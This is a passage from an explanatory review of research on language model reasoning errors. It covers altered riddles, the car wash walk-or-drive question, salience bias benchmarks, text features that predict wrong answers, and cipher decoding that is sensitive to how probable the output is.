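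On average, the models looked for a trick in 82.7% of their answers to real riddles and 49.7% of their answers to altered ones. According to the answer key, 25 of the 30 real riddles and none of the altered ones have a trick as their main answer, so a solver who always gave the main answer would use a trick on 83% of the real riddles and 0% of the altered ones. The models almost matched that rate on real riddles but looked for tricks far too often on altered ones. People used a trick in 63.3% of their answers to real riddles, which is too few, and 11.6% of their answers to altered ones.

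Fascendini and colleagues also report that 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles involved looking for a trick. That figure is less informative than it sounds, because these questions are easy and a literal reading nearly always gives the right answer, which leaves few other ways to get them wrong.

The recitation test links the failures to memory. Models that recited more riddles also solved more of the original riddles, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across the nine models. Within the trials, reciting a riddle one standard deviation better was associated with 43% higher odds of solving it and 24% lower odds of solving its altered version. We would expect this pattern if models recall the old answer. General ability can't easily explain it, because a more able model should do better on both versions.

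Remembering a riddle doesn't necessarily make a model fail the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it got 86.0% of the altered versions right, while Opus got 34.6%. The two models must differ in how they use what they remember. The researchers say they used no extended reasoning mode for any of the nine models, but they explicitly turned it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the others on their default settings. If Gemini's default allows some reasoning before it answers, that could account for part of its lead. The study also doesn't show how Opus or GPT-5.4 would do with reasoning turned on.

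The comparison with people has a weakness too. Each participant answered six questions on paper, with no time limit. The researchers excluded the eight trials in which the participant already knew the riddle, so the people were mostly new to the riddles, while the models had probably seen many of them often. People would be expected to find an unfamiliar riddle hard and a plain question easy. A better test of whether people adapt more flexibly than models would use participants who know the original riddles by heart.

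A few of the altered riddles also leave the famous answer possible. In the original version of one, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, and the only accepted answer is that there are four people. That is the simpler answer, but three people could also have one fish each, with one left over.

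### Medical cases

The same kind of error can matter more in medicine. In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning* (2025), Soffer, Sorin and colleagues used altered puzzles and altered ethical dilemmas to show what they call blind spots in models including OpenAI's o1. They ran each question ten times on seven models, according to a passage from the paper quoted by Mind Matters (2025).

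In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The surgeon is his mother, which many people overlook because they assume that surgeons are men. SciTechDaily describes an altered version in which researchers stated explicitly that the boy's father was the surgeon, yet some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. The stereotype that surgeons are men does not explain this error, so the models were probably repeating the riddle's well-known solution.

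Another case alters a familiar dilemma in which a child needs a blood transfusion to survive, the parents refuse on religious grounds, and the doctors must decide whether to override them. In the altered version, the parents have already consented, but many models still recommended overriding them.

The error in the transfusion case is factual, because the parents had agreed to the transfusion. This makes the case a usable test question, even though ethical dilemmas usually lack an agreed answer. Soffer and colleagues present their cases as illustrations, so they are better evidence that the error occurs than of how common it would be in a hospital. Real patient records also contain much more detail than a short dilemma and seldom resemble a famous one so closely.

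### Could the change be a typing error?

A reader of a near-copy of a famous puzzle might reasonably assume it contains a typo. Most people who ask about three ants on a triangle want the usual problem, in which each ant picks a direction at random and the chance of a collision is 3/4. In a variant from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they never collide. One model wrote that it was interpreting this phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and answered 3/4. The grader marked the answer wrong, but the phrase does look like a mistake, and the response made this interpretation explicit.

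A related defence is that questions phrased like riddles nearly always contain a trick, so it is reasonable to look for one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that even if this is reasonable, the model isn't checking whether the question needs a trick. Their reply is convincing when the question is clear as written, but less so when the question would make more sense with a word corrected.

"Monday" could be a typo for "Sunday", so the cowboy question doesn't rule out the objection. But another altered riddle describes something that has branches, fruit, a trunk and leaves, where the original has branches but no fruit, trunk or leaves, and nobody would make that change by accident. Since the 30 altered riddles include both small and thorough edits, comparing the models' errors on the two kinds would test the objection directly. The human results don't settle it, because participants who didn't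 already know a riddle had no reason to suspect a mistake in it.

The golden sheep problem is the clearest example of a change that can't be a typing error, because the problem includes several sentences about the billionaire, the missing sheep and the contestant's new goal. The transfusion case is nearly as clear. A doctor who suspected that "consented" was a mistake for "refused" would need to check before acting, so silently correcting the word would itself be a serious error.

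Explanations can separate the two possibilities even when the edit is small. If a model took "3 days" for a misprint, its explanation should have described lions that had gone three years without food. The models that chose the lions instead wrote that three days without food was long enough to kill or cripple them, so they had processed the new number and still reached the old conclusion.

A prompt can also state that the wording is intentional. The stricter prompt in the phantom recall experiments comes close by forbidding "standard" interpretations that the puzzle doesn't state. If charitable correction had been the main cause of the errors, that instruction should have removed most of them, but the five open models still got between 44% and 73% of the variants wrong. Those models are fairly small, so some of their errors may have been ordinary failures to solve the puzzle. A stronger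 test would give the same instruction to a model like Opus 4.6, which has learned the originals well and does badly on riddles without a trick.

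## A prominent number against an unstated requirement

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

The right answer is to drive, because a car wash can only wash a car that is there. The question doesn't state this requirement, but it does state a distance of 50 metres, which suggests walking. In most questions about whether to walk or drive, the answer depends on the distance, so a model that has learned to link short distances with walking will nearly always be right. Here that link gives the wrong answer, because the answer is "drive" whether the distance is 50 metres or 50 kilometres. The distance is a surface feature of this question,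 although it would not be one in a question about fetching coffee.

Recall of a familiar puzzle can't explain the original mistakes, because the question wasn't yet famous. A more serious possibility is a charitable reading in which the car is already at the car wash, since nobody with a car at home needs to ask this. But that reading didn't appear in the models' explanations, which were mostly about saving time and fuel by walking.

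### How common the mistake was

Wunderlich asked 53 models the question in February 2026 for Opper, a company that sells access to models (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Eleven chose "drive" on the first attempt. When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite), and 33 were never right.

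Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose "drive". That is a higher rate than for 46 of the 53 models, but more than a quarter of the people still gave the same wrong answer.

Perplexity's Sonar got the first attempt right by arguing that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It gave the same argument in the next ten attempts but concluded "walk" every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose walking even though its response mentioned that one might need to drive the car into the wash.

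The mistake occurs with more than one wording. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 brainteasers, including one about whether to walk or drive a rental car to the return lot. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, averaged 80.3% over the whole set.

By May 2026 the results on the original question depended heavily on whether a model reasoned first. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks tried a 100-foot version in the ordinary chat apps. With thinking off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 gave the same wrong answer word for word, which looks more like one shared failure than four separate ones. With thinking on, all but GPT-5.4 got it right. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in a mode where the model sets how much it thinks, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus was wrong in all three of its modes. Each result comes from a single chat, and the question had been circulating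 for months by then, so a model could have learned the answer in training. An unfamiliar errand with the same requirement would be a better test.

### Measuring the pull of the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly the distance affects the answer. They used seven open-weight models, whose probabilities a researcher can read directly. After each question they added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities that the next word would be WALK or DRIVE:

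s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

This score is in log-odds. Zero means that the two answers are equally likely, a positive score favours walking, and each extra point multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7. If WALK and DRIVE are the only options, the score converts to a probability:

P(walk) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 2.2 therefore gives 1 / (1 + 0.11), or about 90%.

The researchers phrased the car wash question in six ways, with a distance of 100 metres. Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 for Qwen3.5-27B to 13.8 for Qwen3-4B. A score of 13.8 corresponds to odds of about a million to one.

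Two other errands, filling the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away, gave similar results. Over all three errands, the six models preferred the right answer in only 9 of 108 cases. The tyre errand is a weaker test, though, because driving on a flat tyre is a bad idea, and the paper's own list of constraints gives it as an example of a violated precondition.

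Li and colleagues then edited the distance in the car wash question by blanking it out, replacing it with "not far from my home", or contradicting it with "100km away". All three edits moved every model towards driving. Comparable edits to the goal, such as replacing the car wash errand with buying a coffee, usually had smaller effects, and not always in the same direction. The comparison is uneven, though, because 100 km is an extreme distance and the coffee prompt still named the car wash as the destination. The researchers treat these results as a rough indication and rely on a second experiment.

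That experiment, a distance sweep, used the car wash question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. The control was a question about going to a coffee shop at the same distances, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the requirement decided the answer, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance, regardless of the coffee score.

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | Average difference | First distance favouring "drive" to coffee | First distance favouring "drive" to car wash |
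|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

In every model, the two curves had similar shapes, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.97. Both fell as the distance grew, and the car wash curve was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 log-odds. The requirement made walking less likely without ruling it out, so in six models a short enough distance still outweighed it.

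Li and colleagues describe the difference between the curves as roughly constant. That fits GPT-OSS-20B, where the difference was 1.9 at 10 metres and 2.0 on average, but it fits Qwen3-8B less well, where the figures were 8.8 and 4.9. A high correlation doesn't show that the difference is constant, because two curves can correlate perfectly even if one is twice as steep as the other. The main finding still holds, because the distance clearly affected the answer to a question where it should not matter.

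The more serious limitation is that the models had to answer without a chain of thought. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to the coffee shop even when it was 100 kilometres away. Such scores reflect an immediate association and may poorly predict the advice a model would give if it could write a full reply.

### The model that answered "drive"

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave "drive" the higher probability in all six phrasings of the car wash question. Its average score of −2.4 corresponds to a 92% probability of "drive". Judged by accuracy alone, it was the only one of the seven models that understood the problem.

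The sweep suggests instead that the model got the question right because it barely favoured walking anywhere, so a small push was enough to tip it towards driving. For a coffee shop 10 metres away, its score was only +0.9, which means it gave driving a 29% chance. The requirement lowered its score by an average of 2.5, almost the same as the 2.4 for Qwen3.5-27B, which got the question wrong. The two models seem to have weighed the cues in much the same way but differed in how much they favoured walking to begin with.

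A sloping curve alone doesn't prove this. A reader could fully understand the requirement but think there is a 15% chance that the car is already at the car wash. This reader would treat the trip like a trip for coffee only if the car were there. At 10 metres the probability of walking would be 0.15 × 0.71, or about 0.11, which gives a score of −2.1 and matches GPT-OSS-120B. At long distances the reader's curve would settle 1.9 below the coffee curve and fall in parallel with it. The 15% is chosen to fit, but the example shows that reasoning under uncertainty and weighing cues can produce very similar curves.

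GPT-OSS-120B's preference for driving in the sweep evidently didn't carry over to ordinary use, where it writes out its answers. In Wunderlich's test, it answered "drive" in one of ten attempts. Li and colleagues also built a benchmark of 500 everyday questions and had 14 models write out their answers. On questions where something has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash, GPT-OSS-120B was right 31.7% of the time.

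This kind of requirement was the hardest for most of the other models too. Average accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for other kinds, such as a shop that is closed or a sofa that nobody could carry. In 19 scenarios with three versions each, average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% and then 84.3% as the researchers weakened the cue, for example by moving the car wash from 50 metres away to 2 miles.

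### Requirements that no longer apply

A model could also get the car wash question right by always choosing the more cautious option. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the requirement. Replacing a couch with a lamp, for instance, means that the object is light enough to carry. Human raters had to agree on the better choice in both versions. In July 2026 the researchers gave each version to ten models seven times. These are some of the results, in per cent:

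| | Right when the requirement applies | Wrong when it doesn't | Right on car-wash-type scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87 | 24 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 28 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | – |

All ten models applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. The paper defines selectivity as the first column minus the second, so a model that always makes the cautious choice scores zero. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the ten on the first column but fourth on selectivity. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the same ratings were used to decide which scenarios to keep.

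The paper's conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem is true of GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the 16 scenarios of that type. Nearly all their errors were in the other direction.

### Salience bias

The car wash question has one distracting number, while questions in SaliTrap, a July 2026 benchmark, have an average of six. Every SaliTrap question asks for a plan that can't work. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call the tendency to calculate with prominent but irrelevant details while overlooking what the task requires "salience bias".

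One question asks how many trips a worker needs to move 300 kilograms of sand over 120 metres, carrying at most 8 kilograms at a time. It also gives the worker's pace, the cost per trip and a deadline. The worker has to carry the sand in an open funnel, so the sand would run out of the bottom. Other questions involve a compass in a powerful magnetic field, studying to improve the mark on an exam that is already over, and paying a supermarket with arcade tokens. A response counts as correct only if it identifies the problem and does not do the calculation.

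Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, at 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 44.5% and GPT-5.4 41.2%, and the other eight were all below 30%. These scores don't show how often the models would fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote candidate questions to hide the problem better and kept those that a model from a pool of four got wrong. The pool included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

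The scores also don't distinguish between missing the problem and noticing it but calculating anyway. GLM-5.1 scored only 27.1%, but it failed to mention the problem in only 28.6% of its responses, slightly less often than Claude Opus 4.7, at 31.1%. In another 44.0%, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem early and then did the calculation anyway, so a user would still have been warned.

Within each of the four problem types, accuracy was lower on questions with more numbers. This fits the idea that numbers prompt a model to calculate, but the researchers compared different questions, which may differ in other ways. Adding numbers to the same question, as the distance sweep did with distances, would separate the effect of the numbers from the difficulty of the question.

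Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. They took responses in which four models had identified the problem but gone ahead anyway, and asked those models directly whether the impossible step was feasible. More than 90% of the new answers were correct. This is unsurprising, because the models had already identified the problem in their first answers. Cases in which a model never mentioned the problem would be more informative, but the experiment did not include them.

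### Prompt remedies

Adding a short instruction at the start of the prompt greatly improved the SaliTrap scores. The most effective instruction told the model to check whether the task was possible with the tools and conditions given, and to say so and stop if it wasn't. It raised GLM-5.1 from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 13.4% to 42.5%. Warning the model that the question might contain an impossible premise, or requiring it to give a verdict on feasibility first, helped less. When it had to give a verdict first, GLM-5.1 failed to mention the problem in only 0.2% of responses but scored just 43.8%, so it must often have noticed the problem and carried on.

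SaliTrap has no workable plans for comparison. An instruction that made a model object to every plan would look like an excellent remedy.

Li and colleagues used their pairs to check for this, testing three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions necessary for the goal, and break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations gave a statistically significant improvement in selectivity, a gain of 4 points for DeepSeek R1 when told to break the goal into steps. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions made it choose the cautious option 5 points more often when caution wasn't needed. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource was unavailable, raised that error by 31 points in DeepSeek R1.

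None of the instructions helped GPT-5.4 much on car-wash-type scenarios either. Each raised its accuracy by 0.4 points over the 100 scenarios where a requirement applied. It was already at 100% on the other types, so the gain could only have come from the 16 car-wash-type scenarios, where its accuracy rose only two or three points from 47%.

But the format may have hidden a benefit of listing the conditions. The models had to put their choice on the first line, so a model that doesn't reason privately would have had to choose before listing any. On the researchers' earlier benchmark, where models wrote freely, listing the conditions increased the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts. The gain was 10.6 percentage points when a requirement applied and 12.1 when it didn't.

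Two small studies by Jo also suggest that the order of answer and reasoning matters, though they cover one question and one family of models, and Jo was testing prompts for his own interview-coaching product. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered "drive" in 20 attempts without instructions. It answered "drive" in 17 of 20 attempts when the prompt required it to state the situation, task, action and result, but in only 6 of 20 when the prompt instead gave facts about the user, including where the car was parked. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and in terms of the person in the three failures.

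Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the successful prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got 100 correct answers in 100 attempts. We can't tell how much the prompt contributed without a test of the bare question on that model. The same four steps inside the product's much longer prompt produced no correct answers in 20 attempts with one user profile and six in 20 with another.

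Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one test chat, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk" and ended by telling the user to drive. But with the first profile, none of the 20 responses mentioned anywhere that the car had to be at the car wash, so answering too early can't be the whole explanation. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30–60 words, and either instruction could have contributed.

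## Predicting wrong answers from the question text

All the experiments described so far changed a question, or compared versions of it, to see whether the answer would change. Researchers can also leave the questions alone, measure features of their wording, and look for features that correlate with wrong answers. This method can cover hundreds of thousands of questions, and nobody has to guess in advance which word matters, but it finds only correlations.

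Question text can predict either the benchmark's correct label or whether a particular model answers correctly, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose 100 statements in a true/false test contain the word "never", and 90 of them are false. The word then predicts the label well, and would do so even if no model had ever taken the test. Now suppose a model answers "false" to every statement containing "never". It gets 90 of the 100 right, so anyone searching for features of the questions it fails would conclude that "never" predicts correct answers, even though the word causes all ten errors. To catch this, a researcher would have to compare the 90 statements where the word suggests the right label with the ten where it suggests the wrong one.

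### Word sequences that give away the label

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, made that kind of comparison on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, on subjects including law, moral judgement and causal reasoning. Every question in a benchmark has the same options, such as "true" and "false", so a word in the question can be a cue to one of them. The researchers reduced each question to counts of its words and pairs of adjacent words, and also tried a set of readability and vocabulary measures. They trained a logistic regression to predict the correct option from a weighted sum of these features. A classifier this simple can't follow an argument, so any success must come from cues.

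They scored it with Cohen's κ, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the classifier's accuracy and Pe is the accuracy expected by chance. If Pe is 50%, an accuracy of 60% gives κ = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and 80% gives 0.6. The best classifier scored above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. On a few, including a legal benchmark about corporate lobbying and a test of spatial inferences, κ was consistently above 0.6. During feature selection, readability and vocabulary measures, rather than particular words, had worked best for nine of the 19 benchmarks.

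A benchmark with a high κ contains cues, but language models may not use them. To check whether they do, Pacchiardi and colleagues split the test questions into those whose label the classifier had predicted correctly and those it had got wrong, then compared the answers of 44 models from 11 families on the two sets. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI did slightly better on the predictable questions. After correction for multiple testing, the p-values were 0.059 for Meta and OpenAI, 0.089 for Mistral AI and Writer, 0.158 for Anthropic, and above 0.5 for Google and four other families. None of these is below the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence is modest.

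Pacchiardi and colleagues do not claim that the models relied on the cues, because the predictable questions might also be easier. Any competent model would then do better on them, whether or not it used the same words as the classifier. The researchers doubt this explanation because only some model families show the gap. That is a weak reason, since the study had 18 OpenAI models and at least a dozen benchmarks for them, while many of the other families had only two models tested on five benchmarks, which is too little data to reveal a small effect. The researchers acknowledge that settling the question would require experiments that change the words.

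It's also unclear where a language model would have learned such cues. The classifier learned them from labelled questions in the same benchmark. A language model would need to have been trained on that benchmark, or on other text in which the same words go with the same answers.

### Features of the questions a model gets wrong

Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, tried to directly predict a model's hallucinations, which in practice were answers that disagreed with the reference answers. They used 369,837 questions from 13 question-answering datasets and only one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many of the questions test factual knowledge, so the results bear only indirectly on reasoning.

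A language model first marked each question for 17 features that can confuse people, such as vagueness, nested clauses and negation. GPT-4o then answered six paraphrases of the question, which reduced the chance that it was reciting a memorised answer. Watson and colleagues called a question safe if all six answers were right, borderline if one to three were wrong, and risky if four or more were wrong. A regression estimated how much each feature changed the odds of a riskier category with the other features held fixed:

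| Feature of the question | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Lacks specificity | 2.38 |
| Complex clauses | 1.76 |
| Negation | 1.36 |
| Excessive detail | 1.28 |
| Words that refer back, such as "it" | 1.24 |
| Rare words | 1.10 |
| Specialised subject | 1.00 |
| Superlatives | 0.90 |
| Clear purpose | 0.85 |
| Answerable as asked | 0.33 |

An odds ratio above 1 means higher risk. If 20% of a group of questions are risky, the odds are 0.25. Otherwise similar questions that lack specificity would have odds of 0.25 × 2.38 = 0.595, or a 37% chance of being risky. For answerable questions, the chance would fall to about 8%. This last result is nearly true by definition, because a model can't correctly answer a question that has no answer.

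The researchers were surprised that rare words and superlatives, which often confuse people, had so little effect. But their design makes such effects hard to detect. They measured the features on the original question, while GPT-4o answered paraphrases with deliberately different wording. Paraphrasing may have removed a rare word, but it probably would have left a vague question vague. Averaging over six paraphrases also removes most of the influence of any particular word, which is what a study of token bias needs to measure.

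The pooled result for question length is misleading. Across the whole collection, longer questions were less risky, with a rank correlation of −0.27. But the risk rose with length when GPT-4o had to compose its own answer, and stayed low and flat when it only had to find the answer in a given passage. The negative correlation probably arises because the safer formats have longer questions. Similar distortions could affect the odds ratios in the table, because they come from a regression that didn't adjust for dataset or format. But the main features' associations with risk kept the same direction when the researchers left out one dataset at a time, so no single dataset determines those directions.

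### Text predictors and internal probes

The odds ratios describe the average effect of a feature, not how well it predicts a model's success on a particular question. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested how well very simple text features, such as length, digit density and counts of certain words, predict that success. They mainly studied whether models know which questions they can answer, and used the text features as a comparison.

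Prediction was measured with the AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a better score to a random question the model answered correctly than to a random one it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In seven combinations of model and benchmark, features of the question alone scored between 0.502 (GPT-4o on factual questions) and 0.662 (Gemini Flash on legal ones), so they explained little. In three of the seven, they still matched or beat the model's own yes/no judgements of whether it could answer, averaged over 20 attempts.

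A richer description of the text gives better predictions. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used an OpenAI model to turn each question into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the text's meaning. They trained a classifier on these embeddings to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. They compared this classifier with a probe, which uses the answering model's internal activations (the numbers passing through its network) after it has processed the question but before it starts to answer.

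The probe is simple. It takes the average activation over questions that the model got right, μ_right, and the average over those it got wrong, μ_wrong. The difference between them gives a direction, w = μ_right − μ_wrong. A new question with activation h then gets the score

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means that the question lies towards the side of the ones the model got right.

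The researchers trained both predictors on trivia questions and tested them on other trivia and on five different kinds of question. These are the AUROC values for two of their six open-weight models:

| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B, text | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Llama 3.3 70B, text | Llama 3.3 70B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
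| Countries of cities | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

On trivia, the text predictor beat the probe for five of the six models. On the other factual questions and simple arithmetic, the probe did better in every case but one (Qwen 2.5 7B on the medals questions). The text predictor's worst score was 0.34, on simple arithmetic for a version of DeepSeek R1. A score that far below 0.5 means that features associated with right answers in trivia were associated with wrong answers in arithmetic. The predictor had evidently learned something specific to trivia questions rather than a general sign of difficulty.

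The probe also relies only on the question, since the model computes its activations from that text. But those activations can reflect whether a name is familiar. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, the highest scores went to Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The probe outperformed embeddings from one other model, but this is only weak evidence of how it would compare with the best possible text predictor.

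Neither method could predict success on GSM8K, where the highest score for either was 0.601. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same dataset, it did reasonably well on every dataset, including GSM8K. The activations therefore do contain some information about such problems, but what the probe learned from trivia didn't transfer to them. The conditions were also unusual, because the models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems. Llama 3 8B Instruct did far better in the *GSM-Symbolic* experiments, where it wrote out its steps, so the models here probably wrote out few steps. When a model does write out its steps, the probe reads the activations before much of what decides the answer has happened.

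### When the right answer is an improbable string

Some errors depend more on what the right answer is than on how the question is worded. *Embers of Autoregression* predicts, based on how language models are trained, that they will do worse when the right answer is an improbable string. It predicts this even for deterministic tasks, where the answer follows from a fixed rule.

The paper's main example is rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places, so "bja" decodes to "own" and "bjy" to "owl". The rule is equally easy to apply to both, but when GPT-4 was given the encoded form of "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", it decoded the last word as "own".

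To measure the effect, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less probable versions by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"). They then shuffled most of the words in those versions to make a third, very improbable set ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. The encoded texts were about equally improbable in each set, so input probability doesn't explain the gap.

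Bayes' rule shows why a statistical predictor would behave this way:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the encoded text, and the second how probable the answer is as ordinary text. If a model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second wouldn't matter. Suppose instead that the encoded letters favour "owl" over "own" by only 19 to 1, while "own" is a thousand times more probable after "a bridge of their". The combined odds are then 19 to 1,000, and "own" wins with a probability of 98%. A model that could read the letters far more reliably, with odds of 100,000 to 1, would choose "owl" 99% of the time. (These numbers are invented, and the researchers don't claim that a model literally performs this calculation.)

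The same reasoning predicts how a model will fail on a cipher it has barely learned. With a shift of ten, GPT-4's answers often had nothing to do with the input. Given an encoded sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a university, it produced the beginning of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

The effect also appeared in other tasks. When GPT-4 had to put a reversed list of words back in order, its accuracy was 97% if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was improbable. For translating Pig Latin into English, the figures were 83% and 28%. The drop was much smaller for forming acronyms from the first letters of words, from 76% to 67%.

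A user can spot vagueness or negation by reading the question, but measuring the probability of the right answer requires knowing that answer. This makes the probability more useful for explaining errors than for anticipating them. The paper's other main predictor, how common the task is, can be judged without the answer. When decoding shift ciphers, GPT-4 got at least half of the ordinary sentences right with shifts of one, three and thirteen, which are the ones people use most. For every other shift, it got less than 3% right. It scored 76% with a shift of three but 2% with a shift of two, although two involves less counting.

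### The follow-up on o1, and later tests

These results come from GPT-4 in 2023, with prompts that didn't ask for a chain of thought. The effect remains when models write out the steps. Researchers at Princeton and Yale found that probability, memorisation and noisy reasoning all influenced how well models decoded shift ciphers with a chain of thought, according to The Decoder's *language models use a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning*.

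In October 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their *Embers* experiments on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. If the sentences are comparable with those in the original paper, this 45-point gap is no smaller than GPT-4's 38-point gap, so o1-preview was better at decoding but no less sensitive to the probability of the answer.

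The effect of rare tasks did shrink. In the original experiments, GPT-4 formed acronyms from first letters 76% of the time and from second letters 3% of the time. For o1, the figures were 100% and 99.9%. Scores this close to 100% can hide a difference, so the researchers made two tasks harder. o1 was then substantially better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order when every word began with "i". It also decoded improbable sentences better with the common shift of thirteen than with a shift of twelve.

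OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported its length, which gave McCoy and colleagues a second measure of difficulty. On all four tasks they tested for output probability, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, though it got nearly all of both right. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could affect o1 while it writes its chain of thought, or when it chooses between possible chains.

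Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, reported a similar pattern in GPT-4o. The model decoded 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words:

| Shift | English words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the encoded forms of some common words. That is plausible for a shift of three, but less so for shifts of six and nine, because text encoded with them is much rarer. A preference for probable output would explain all three gaps, although nonsense words may also be harder to process because they split into unfamiliar tokens.

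When Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a table of letter substitutions before answering, its tables were correct for both kinds of text, so ignorance of the cipher wasn't the problem. In that format, it still got only 2% of the texts completely right at a shift of nine, counting encoding and decoding together.

*Strategy-Induct* (2026) includes some newer reasoning models, such as o3-mini, but it compares common shifts with rare ones and doesn't vary the probability of the answer, so it leaves open how strongly that probability affects the reasoning models of 2026. Prompts with an explicit procedure helped most on the rare shifts, possibly because they explained how to wrap around from Z to A.

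### Hard questions and misleading ones

A feature that goes with wrong answers may mislead the model, or it may only mark questions that are harder for other reasons. Imagine a model that gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and for which negation makes no difference at all. Suppose that negation is more common in hard questions:

| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Overall accuracy |
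|---|---|---|---|
| With negation | 90 of 100 | 200 of 400 | 58% |
| Without negation | 360 of 400 | 50 of 100 | 82% |

Researchers who ignored difficulty would find a gap of 24 points and might attribute it to negation. Matching removes the gap by comparing only questions of the same difficulty.

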